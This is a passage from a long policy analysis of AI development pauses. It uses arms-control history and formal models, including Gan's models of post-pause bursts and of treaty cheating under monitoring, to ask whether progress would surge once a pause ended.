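A scientific ban had a different outcome. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms. The Academy could not enforce the halt, but scientists observed it. The next year, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with strict guidelines and a ban on certain experiments. Some of those rules have since loosened, but the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before 1974.

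Heninger also used nuclear power to show that people don't usually expect overhangs. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs by a factor of ten. Heninger argues that if they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect reactors to become a million times cheaper. He concedes that the trend would probably have ended anyway, and the millionfold figure is not a serious forecast because he fitted the trend to only four years of data.

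Some readers thought nuclear power was a good example of an overhang. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. But the workforce and factories needed to build them have shrunk, so one of these readers expected that if the rules changed, growth would be slow at first and faster once the industry had recovered. British battleship building in the 1930s went much the same way, with designs ready before the factories were. Heninger replied that his examples only looked like overhangs, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like one.

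### Why overhangs might be rare

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. The first is that bans rarely end completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposes it has become poorer. When a ban does end, new rules often replace it, as they did after Asilomar. He cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff on close American state referendums. About 40 percent of the policies that passed were still in force a century later, and most of the others ended within a few decades.

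His second explanation is that a ban drives away money and people. New technologies often lose money at first and depend on investors' excitement. Under a ban, investors stop expecting the technology to be the next big thing, and students choose other careers. Investors may come back quickly when the ban ends, but rebuilding a skilled workforce takes longer.

The third is that a ban reduces demand for the input. Jet engine makers did not need racing drivers as customers, so the stalled land speed record did not affect them. But AI developers are among the biggest buyers of the chips they use, and if they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less reason to improve their products. Britain's armor makers, who lost nearly all their capacity under the naval treaties, are an extreme example of this effect.

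The first two explanations are weaker for weapons than for commercial products. A government can end its own moratorium with a speech, as Khrushchev did, without defeating a coalition in a legislature. Weapons laboratories also don't depend on investors, and a state can pay its scientists to stay. This may be why bursts appeared in three of the eight recent arms limits but hardly ever in Heninger's graphs. The first explanation also offers little reassurance about a plan with a built-in restart date, such as *AI 2040 Plan A*.

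### Whether AI is different

One reader of the AI Impacts study suggested that most technologies have no overhang because research on the technology itself limits their progress. AI may be different if compute limits its progress, because compute will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

This is a good objection, and the study's own data give it some support. Racing cars and high-altitude aircraft both depended on engines that other people were developing for other purposes, and the records for both rose quickly once the new engines were available. Two cases picked out afterward prove little, but they are the ones that most resemble the situation in the AI argument. Heninger's third explanation partly answers the objection, since it implies that chips would improve more slowly without AI companies as customers.

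The forum essay *against argument from overhang risk* extends that answer to other inputs. It predicts that a pause would reduce spending on chip research, chip factories, AI research and supporting infrastructure, and draw fewer people into the field. Some of that work has to be done step by step, so developers could not do it all at once when the pause ended.

A commenter replied with a rough calculation for a three-year pause. After three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, the same budget would buy 64 times as much computing power. Better algorithms might add another factor of 64, and companies that doubled their spending each year would add a factor of eight. The largest training run could then be effectively about 32,000 times bigger than before the pause. The author answered that this ignored the main point, because it assumed that everyone would keep investing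 at full speed. The commenter countered that chipmakers also sell to video gamers, and that demand for running existing AI models would keep growing.

Much of this disagreement is about what kind of pause each side has in mind. Another commenter agreed with the author about a complete halt to AI research, but thought a cap on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem.

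Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, doubts that history contains a really good comparison. A good one would be a technology with an input like training compute, whose growth was steady until something outside the field stopped it. He expects progress after an AI pause to fall somewhere between full catch-up and a return to the old rate. Companies learn from each large training run how to do a larger one, and successful models bring in the revenue and staff for the next. A pause interrupts both processes, which makes full catch-up less likely.

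### How much a null result is worth

Of the several hundred graphs, the only ones that can test the claim are those where something outside the technology stopped progress and the interruption later ended. Heninger doesn't say how many meet that condition. If a search found no bursts after 300 such interruptions, the true share that end in a burst would probably be below about 1 percent, but with only five interruptions it could be as high as 45 percent. The study discusses just three interruptions that ended (the war, Prohibition and the DNA halt), and only the war comes with a usable record of progress before and after.

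The collections also contain little about arms control. They include explosives, rifles and British warships, but the warship series stops in 1876, long before the naval treaties. Heninger relied on memory to find bans that later ended, and he overlooked the naval treaties until a reader suggested them. He didn't think they changed his conclusion much.

His method could also miss smaller bursts. He began by looking for graphs that returned to their old trend, so he could have overlooked a burst that closed only part of the gap. On a graph that covers a century, one very fast year might be a single point, which is easy to miss.

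No later historical search on this scale seems to have appeared, and recent work has relied more on formal models. Models can't settle the disagreement about inputs, because their starting assumptions already include an answer to it. The models in Gan and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, for instance, both assume that compute keeps growing whatever a lab does, which Heninger doubts.

A wide search is still a useful check on case histories, because it includes the dull cases they tend to leave out. Heninger's graphs show that technologies often stall for decades and seldom return to the old trend afterward. This is a good reason not to assume full catch-up after an AI pause. It is much weaker evidence against a partial burst, particularly if the pause leaves demand for chips mostly intact. Heninger's conclusion is also milder than his one-word summary. He thinks AI progress would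 more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one, but he still considers an overhang plausible and worth worrying about.

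## Models of progress and cheating during a pause

In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a formal model mainly intended to show how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI if each feared that the other would secretly restart. His equations can also be used to estimate roughly how quickly AI would improve in the burst after a pause if everyone restarted together.

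### How progress works in the model

The model covers one stretch of AI progress. It begins when AI systems can do the work of machine learning engineers, and it ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. The speed of progress is

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability | 0 at the start of the stretch, 1 at the end |
| φ(F) | Research productivity of systems with capability F | Rises tenfold from F = 0 to F = 1 |
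| K | Installed compute | Doubles every six months |
| x | Share of compute used to develop more capable systems | One half at full speed |
| ε | How strongly research responds to extra compute | One half |

The second part of the formula, (xK)^ε, is research capacity. With ε at one half, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its research capacity. Compute quadruples in a year, so research capacity doubles in a year.

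At full speed, AI development takes 18 months to cover the whole scale. The first half takes about 15 months and the second about three, because AI systems speed up progress as they help with research. The 18 months is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

### An overhang calculated from the equation

Gan did not make the calculation below, but it uses his equation and numbers. Suppose all developers pause for two years at the start of the stretch while their compute keeps growing. If we set their research capacity to 1 on the day they stop, it doubles every year, reaching 2^(t/12) after t months.

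Productivity depends only on how capable the systems already are. Covering the stretch therefore takes the same total amount of research capacity whenever developers do the work. Without a pause, capacity added up over 18 months is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, which is 1.83. After a two-year pause, capacity has doubled twice and starts at 4. The developers then need T months, where

4 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

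This gives T = 6.5 months. The table shows the same calculation for pauses in which research capacity grows at half its usual speed or not at all. In both cases, growth returns to normal when the pause ends.

| Two-year pause | Capacity at restart | Months to cover the stretch | Finishing month | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Capacity grows at full speed | 4 | 6.5 | 30.5 | 12.5 |
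| Capacity grows at half speed | 2 | 11.2 | 35.2 | 17.2 |
| Capacity does not grow | 1 | 18 | 42 | 24 |

If capacity grows at its full rate during the pause, developers then advance in a burst, covering the stretch of progress in a little over a third of the usual time, but they still finish about a year late. If capacity doesn't grow during the pause, there is no burst, and the two-year pause delays everything by two years.

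The middle row matters because Heninger expects chips to improve more slowly when AI developers stop buying them. Halving the growth of capacity makes the burst much milder but doesn't prevent it.

In this model, developers never fully catch up after a pause, however long it lasts. On any date after the restart, they have as much compute as they would have had without the pause, but their systems are less capable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an earlier paper by Gan, gives the general formula, in which a lab has to make up all the research capacity it gave up while it waited. Catching up fully would require something the model leaves out, such as a stock of untested ideas or money saved during the pause.

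The speedup is greatest at the restart, when progress is four times as fast as it was when developers stopped. By the end of the stretch, progress is only about twice as fast as it would have been at that level without a pause, but it would have been fast there anyway. The second half of the scale takes about 1.4 months instead of 2.9, which leaves people very little time to study each new system.

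The result also depends heavily on ε. If research sped up in full proportion to compute, the stretch would take about three months after a two-year pause instead of 6.5 months. Ten times as much compute roughly triples research capacity in Gan's model. Davidson's figure for the same increase is a fivefold speedup, which falls between Gan's assumption and full proportionality.

### Whether a burst adds danger

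In this kind of model, a burst can make development safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the danger of an AI catastrophe into the danger that builds up each month a system of a given capability is in use and the danger that comes with each step up to a more capable system. A lab that restarts with more compute takes the same steps but spends less time at each dangerous level, so less of the first kind of danger builds up.

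In the paper's example, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A one-year pause at the start lowers that chance by about 5 percentage points, even if the lab learns nothing about safety while it waits. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab then waits with a dangerous system already in use.

The saving depends on danger rising only in proportion to speed, which people who worry about overhangs would dispute.

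A lab also doesn't have to use its overhang to speed up development. In the same example, a lab that spends a year on safety research, then develops at its old pace and uses the extra compute to serve customers, reduces the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent. A rule on the speed of development after a pause could therefore matter as much as the pause.

### A rival that starts early

The agreement model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower's speed is

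own research + δ × (F − F_B)

Here F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader's work. Gan calls this process diffusion. In his example, δ is 10.6 percent, and diffusion initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower increasingly depends on its own slow research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed a, the starting gap is G, and diffusion closes the gap at a rate δ, the time needed is ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ. Gan calls this the follower's catch-up time, meaning the time to reach the leader rather than to return to an old trend. Both the six-month lag and the 12 months come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan used them to calculate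 the share of diffusion.

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing, so a follower that cheats later starts with more research capacity. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts cheating one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. This time would fall faster if the follower relied less on diffusion, which doesn't speed up as compute grows.

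If two countries are equally capable and a cheater gains a decisive advantage only by completing the whole stretch, its rival has as long to respond as the stretch takes in the overhang calculation. That is 18 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 11.2 months if it starts one year in and 6.5 months if it starts two years in. The response window therefore gets shorter as the overhang grows.

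### The agreement game

To find out when an agreement can hold, Gan assigns each country a payoff for four outcomes. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control, meaning the power that comes from leading in AI, is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless one advances while the other pauses. The chance of survival is 90 percent if both pause, 80 percent if one advances and 60 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

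| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each gets a payoff of 1.0, though each would get 2.5 from a shared pause.

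Monitoring can change this. Let m be its intensity, the average number of times a month that it would expose a rival's cheating. If it exposes the cheating within the response window of w months, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from a race. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets more from racing than the 0.6 it gets from waiting.

The chance that the cheater escapes detection until the window closes is e^(−mw). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if

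e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Solving for m gives a minimum of 0.383 ÷ w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

There is also a maximum m of 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, that either country will accept, because monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m and a shared pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The minimum and maximum are equal when the window is 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Most either country will pay for (m) | Can the agreement hold? |
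|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and cooperation fails after that. Neither country has cheated by then, and the gap between their AI systems is the same as on the first day. Enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh the agreement's benefits to them.

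At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch only 32 percent of cheaters in time. It deters them because they have so much to lose if caught. A government that wanted at most a one-in-ten chance of a successful breakout would need more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Even an agreement that can hold might fail, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

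### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | Never |

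In the example of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8. A breakout begun then would not have time to succeed before the scheduled restart.

Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable. Both countries commit to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors check this. In the example, this raises the chance of survival under the agreement from 90 to 93.2 percent. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

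The United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A delay that long would rule out the agreement in this example from the first day.

Slower compute growth would also help. If research capacity grew at half its usual speed during the pause and returned to normal only when somebody cheated, the window would take twice as long to shrink, reaching 6.89 months at about month 38, after the pause was due to end. This is a reason to limit hardware as well as AI development, as Davidson proposes.

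### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says these dates depend on his inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He says there is no evidence to guide his choice of values for survival and control. The monitoring cost is also illustrative.

The dates change a lot when he takes the chances of survival from his own simulations, in which a shared 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent risk of catastrophe and a race carries an 80 percent risk. At first, the threat to restart isn't believable, because the leader would rather wait and lose its lead than enter such a dangerous race. Safety research eventually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where full-speed development by one lab carries a 25 percent risk, a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

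What counts as a decisive gain is just as uncertain. In the main example, the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. But if the leader stays paused for the full 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches the end of the stretch first, at month 39.6. Breaking out would therefore help the follower only if it could use a temporary lead, for example to threaten the other country.

The safety benefit of a shared pause also depends on an assumption about how the race ends. If the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI, a shared two-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If both countries have to finish safely, the same pause lowers the risk from 99 percent to 79 percent.

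The model includes only two countries, so no third country can keep developing AI outside the agreement. Monitoring never raises a false alarm. The countries also make only one round of decisions, without the repeated renewals that Gan thinks might make cooperation easier. The shrinking window is a more robust result than the date, because it follows whenever the cheater's research capacity grows during the pause.

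### Older ideas about time to react

Concern about reaction time is much older than AI. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, credited a recent change in thinking about arms control largely to officials' attention to surprise attack. The next year he and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treats arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. They were less concerned with the number of weapons than with whether either side would gain by striking first. If one side would, a government might attack merely because it feared that the other was about to.

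The blog Isegoria reprints a passage from Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that explains why having time to decide makes both sides safer. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait and check when the evidence is unclear. Its enemy knows this, so it can wait too. Schelling saw a conflict between this safety and disarmament, because a country with too few weapons might feel it had to act in haste or lose the chance to act at all.

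The same problem could arise in an AI pause. A country with a 12-month response window could spend two months investigating a suspicious data center, but one with a six-month window would be under pressure to restart before it was sure. A false alarm could then end the pause, a danger that Gan's model excludes.

Later researchers added deadlines to the mathematics of inspection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) studies cases with a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation. Gan links such a deadline to the growth of compute, so it gets shorter while the agreement is in force. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating are fast enough at the start of his pause but too slow a year later.

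Schelling also saw that banning a weapon doesn't remove the ability to make it. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he compared countries that could build nuclear weapons to Switzerland, which in his view had no real army but could have one within a day of deciding to. He thought the useful question was how many weapons a country could produce, and how quickly. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but he thought India might need only a few weeks to assemble some.

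Schelling expected a disarmed world to be "a nervous world." He thought a dozen countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at once and attack one another's nuclear facilities, and the first to rearm could threaten the rest. An AI pause during which compute keeps growing has a similar weakness, because each year more countries could restart quickly. But nobody has seen the world Schelling described, and governments may not keep such plans ready for as long as he feared. The American program to stay ready for atmospheric tests after 1963 had faded by the late 1970s.

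### Why countries resist monitoring

In Gan's model, countries buy monitoring as they would any other service. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors and equipment usually cost a negligible amount compared with an arms race or a war. They see the main obstacle to arms control as the risk that monitoring exposes military secrets, since inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

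In the model, one country might arm and another monitors it. An agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country would gain by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no agreement, even when both countries would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find that some agreement would always be possible if monitoring exposed no other secrets, even when one country could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slow country would learn of any cheating at once and respond at the same speed as it would have without an agreement. It would be no worse off, and both countries would have saved the cost of an arms race until the cheating began.

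In Gan's model, even free and instant detection comes too late if a country needs longer to restart than its rival needs to catch up. Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about slow responses. The models differ because the leading country in Gan's has stopped and must start again, while Coe and Vaynman assume that the agreement doesn't slow the response. Their assumption is doubtful for a long pause, because teams may scatter and equipment may decay.

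Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties succeeded where broader limits failed because spies could check on the building of large warships without inspections. This explains well why the treaties limited battleships, though Italy still exceeded the size limit.

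The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were hand-picked, so they show that the problem can be very costly, but not how often it prevents an agreement.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI. Large data centers are visible and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to monitor than a biological weapons program hidden in ordinary industry. But the same data center may serve customers, scientists, spies and the military. A monitor checking for banned training runs could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute and where its bottlenecks are.

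Better monitoring technology may not solve this. AI tools that help detect a banned training run can also extract secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will share less, which will leave the other side less sure and lead it to ask for more access. Daley compares the problem to the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology.

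Monitors also have to detect cheating before the cheater finishes building a banned system. Discovering the system after its developers have trained and copied it provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning." He therefore wants monitoring throughout training, and he wants the parties to agree in advance on how they will respond to a violation.

All this makes the fixed price of monitoring in Gan's model look optimistic. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out the harm from exposed secrets. As the response window shrinks, countries need more monitoring, and each extra inspection may reveal more than the last. Inspections would then do more harm just when countries needed more of them, and the agreement could fail well before month 18.9. Methods that confirm compliance without revealing anything else would have the opposite effect, but Daley says it is still conjecture that they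 can work against a determined government.

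## How far the cases carry over to AI

A pause on training more capable AI systems would stop different work than the test moratorium or the naval treaties did, and it would allow different work to continue. The table compares the three.

| | Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | Battleships, 1922–36 | A pause on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grew during the halt | Knowledge from calculation and old test data | Engines, steel and aircraft, while British gun and armor plants shrank | Chips and data centers, unless the pause covers them too |
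| What designers could still do | Calculate and run tiny experiments | Finish whole designs on paper | Try ideas on small models |
| What outsiders could see | Most explosions, but few preparations | Hulls, for years before the ships were ready | Data centers, but little of what runs in them |
| Time from restart to result | Days for a prepared test | About four years | Probably weeks or months |
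| Who ended the halt, and why | Khrushchev, during the Berlin crisis | A date in the treaties, though Japan also wanted out | Depends on the agreement |

### What would keep growing

Chipmakers would lose orders under an AI pause, as British armor makers did under the naval treaties. But people would keep using existing AI models, which run on the same kinds of chips that developers use for training. When the pause ended, developers could switch many of those chips to training with little rebuilding.

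Recent growth in compute is a poor guide to how fast compute would grow during a pause. The growth rates in Plan A and Gan's model assume that AI companies or governments keep paying for more compute.

Some opponents of a pause expect it to drive away investment. The forum essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on rising investment and on Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips. It argues that investors scare easily, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" and leave only Moore's law to drive progress. Compute that doubled every two years would grow about sixfold during a five-year pause, compared with about a thousandfold if it doubled every six months, as in Gan's model.

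That essay opposes a pause because AI might never recover from one, while the overhang argument is that AI would recover too fast. The same pause couldn't have both effects. A halt that let companies keep selling existing models would probably preserve much of the investment, and therefore much of the overhang, but one that frightened investors away would lead to far less overhang.

### What developers could prepare

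Japanese designers could plan Yamato on paper because engineers knew roughly how a bigger ship would behave. American bomb designers made slower progress without tests. AI researchers would be in between. They can try an idea on a small model and estimate how well it would work on a large one, so they could finish a pause with a stock of promising methods, although the benefits of some methods appear only at full scale.

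When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, readers disagreed about whether algorithms would keep improving under a limit on computing power. One commenter thought that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so limiting large training runs would slow that progress too. He gave no data for the figure. Another thought that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If he is right, even a strict limit on data centers could fail suddenly. Nuclear arms control never had this problem, because a bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium.

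The greatest difference is how quickly a successful design can spread. In the late 1930s, each new battleship needed its own guns, armor and aiming equipment, and shortages of these stretched the naval buildup over several years. A trained AI model is a file, so after a pause its owner could copy a single successful model to every suitable data center within days.

### How long a rival would have

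Battleships were hard to build in secret, and large nuclear tests were hard to hide. The Soviet Union also announced that it would resume testing. A breach of an AI pause might give no such sign, because a government could see a rival's data center and still not know whether it was serving customers or training a banned model.

The United States could wait almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests before resuming its own. In AI, eight months may be longer than the whole American lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23 with a score that an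 American model had first beaten on April 23, a gap of six months.

These figures compare released models, and companies also have stronger ones they haven't released. The figures also don't measure how much a lead matters. In 1961 both countries could already do terrible damage to each other, so a better warhead changed little. A six-month lead in AI might matter just as little, or the leader might use its AI to speed up its own research so much that rivals could never catch up. Nobody knows which would happen, and the answer matters more to the comparison than anything in the naval records.

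### Two ways to read the history

The physical differences between AI and weapons suggest that a burst of AI development after a pause would be more intense than the weapons buildups were, and that the old cases understate the danger. Chips have many uses, so they would probably keep improving during a pause. Once an AI system works, it can be copied, which removes most of the delay between the first success and large-scale deployment. Better AI also helps build better AI, whereas finishing one battleship did not speed up the next.

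The history also supports a more hopeful reading. In most of the weapons cases, threat and spending explain the bursts better than stored capability does. Britain's air force budget grew faster than its navy's in the 1930s, although no naval treaty had limited aircraft. France stopped testing in 1996, after six tests, because it had what it wanted. No known rush has followed the end of New START, despite the warheads in storage. If an AI pause ended because both governments were satisfied that it was safe to resume, the outcome would look more like the French and New START cases than like Berlin in 1961.

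But AI developers would have commercial reasons to hurry when a pause ended, however friendly the governments were. A company that restarted slowly could lose its business to one that restarted fast, whereas nobody lost customers when France stopped testing. Governments that could agree on a pause could presumably also agree to limit the speed of development afterward, and without such a limit the hopeful reading is much weaker.

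Even a partial burst could do harm. A commenter on the earlier essay *AI pause will likely backfire* expected progress to catch up only partly, so powerful AI would arrive later but people would have less time in the critical period just before it. The physical differences make a partial burst more likely in AI than in either famous case. Full catch-up seems less likely, since it usually didn't happen in the past, even when governments were spending heavily.

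### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects to how nuclear analogies have come to dominate AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to win the race to advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy and hiding the real security risks. She wants the government to have more time to deal with those risks.

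She also points out that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, whereas the heads of a few private companies decide when to release AI models. The harm from a release comes later, when other people misuse the models. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving individuals so much responsibility.

Eisenhower and Khrushchev could halt nuclear tests by giving orders to their own laboratories, and no private company was planning to test a bomb. A government that agreed to pause AI would have to bind companies that own the models and data centers and answer to shareholders. That makes an AI pause harder to begin. It might also make it harder for a government to break the pause secretly, since it would need the help of many private employees who could report it.

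Daley makes more limited use of the nuclear cases, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic." People can learn from arms control how to think about inspection, secrets and doubt, but it can't show that the United States and China have a reason to hold back. Nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no comparable reason to accept limits, and it won't want monitoring that would warn its rival. Daley's example assumes that both governments expect any lead to be short, and he doesn't claim to have shown that they do.

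This restriction is fair, and it applies to the overhang argument as much as to the case for a pause. Governments can learn from weapons history how a burst of building happens and what contributes to it, but not whether a six-month lead in AI is decisive.

Noah Rothman, a writer at the conservative magazine National Review, attacks a different comparison in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026). He notes that campaigners who want to freeze AI have modeled their campaign on the Nuclear Freeze movement of the late 1970s and 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. He responds by quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity."

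Opponents in the 1980s often argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. That objection fits AI badly, because the United States is ahead and a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead. Rothman's target also has little bearing on bursts of weapons building, because the two governments never adopted the freeze and nobody saw how it would have ended. Campaigners can use the movement as a precedent for building public pressure without assuming that it shows how an AI freeze would work.

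### A draft treaty with limits on training, chips and research

People who design AI pauses try to prevent breakout in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has published one of the strictest plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

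The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could still use existing AI systems.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or equivalent computing power, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level. A data center with 100,000 could in principle reach it in about three hours.

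Small hidden clusters are therefore a much smaller danger than big legal ones. After North Korea expelled inspectors, it needed half a year to turn its sealed fuel rods into bomb material. A country that expelled AI inspectors from a large data center could begin training the same day. The data center could perform 10^24 operations in three hours. A dangerous model would probably need far more, so the rest of the world would have longer to respond, but perhaps not very long. The treaty would track new chips as factories made them, but the stock could keep growing during the halt.

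The draft treaty also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Soviet scientists could sketch a superbomb during the test moratorium, and Japan could design Yamato while the naval limits were in force, because those agreements covered explosions and ships, not research. A research ban is meant to prevent countries from saving up designs in this way. It would also be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since people can develop ideas without a building to inspect, and inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

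Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. They admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

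### A slowdown with a restart date

Plan A would let AI advance further before pausing it. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal, and with it the full pause runs from 2035 to 2040.

The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the AI 2040 plan's measures to prevent breakout. Research becomes open, and lagging companies and countries can catch up to near the frontier. Chip tracking and controls on training runs are meant to ensure that no state can safely turn a large data center into a sudden superintelligence project.

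Japan left the naval treaties partly because they set a lower ratio for its fleet than for its rivals'. Letting other countries catch up during an AI pause would remove that reason for leaving, but more countries could then race if the deal collapsed, which is the danger Toby Ord warned about.

Setting a restart date in advance has a mixed record. A date agreed years ahead would give everyone the same notice, whereas Khrushchev could end the test moratorium whenever it suited him. But Britain laid two battleship keels on the first day it could, because it had known the date for years. New START also had a known end date, and ten months later there is no sign of a rush to build. A date gives everyone time to prepare, whether to proceed cautiously or to race, so the rules for the period after 2040 matter at least as much as the date.

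Pause supporters who criticize Plan A mostly dislike its growing stock of chips. One commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement would rather restrict compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Another wanted to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. A Plan A co-author replied that a much longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A."

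A much smaller stock of chips could make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage while legal data centers were plentiful, but it might give a large one if most of them had been dismantled. The naval powers faced a mild version of this problem, since a few extra battleships mattered more when every fleet was small.

### Keeping dangerous AI years away

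Another proposal, published in September 2026, borrows its main idea from the Iran deal. Negotiators would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or can help somebody carry out a biological attack. The margin is large so that governments would still have time to react if the estimate was three years and the truth turned out to be one.

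Under a moving limit, negotiators could allow a stronger model if they also cut the number of chips that anyone could hold. If somebody leaked a more efficient algorithm, the authority in charge could order companies to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones. A moving limit deals with the problem in Gan's model, where a fixed pause becomes easier to break as compute grows.

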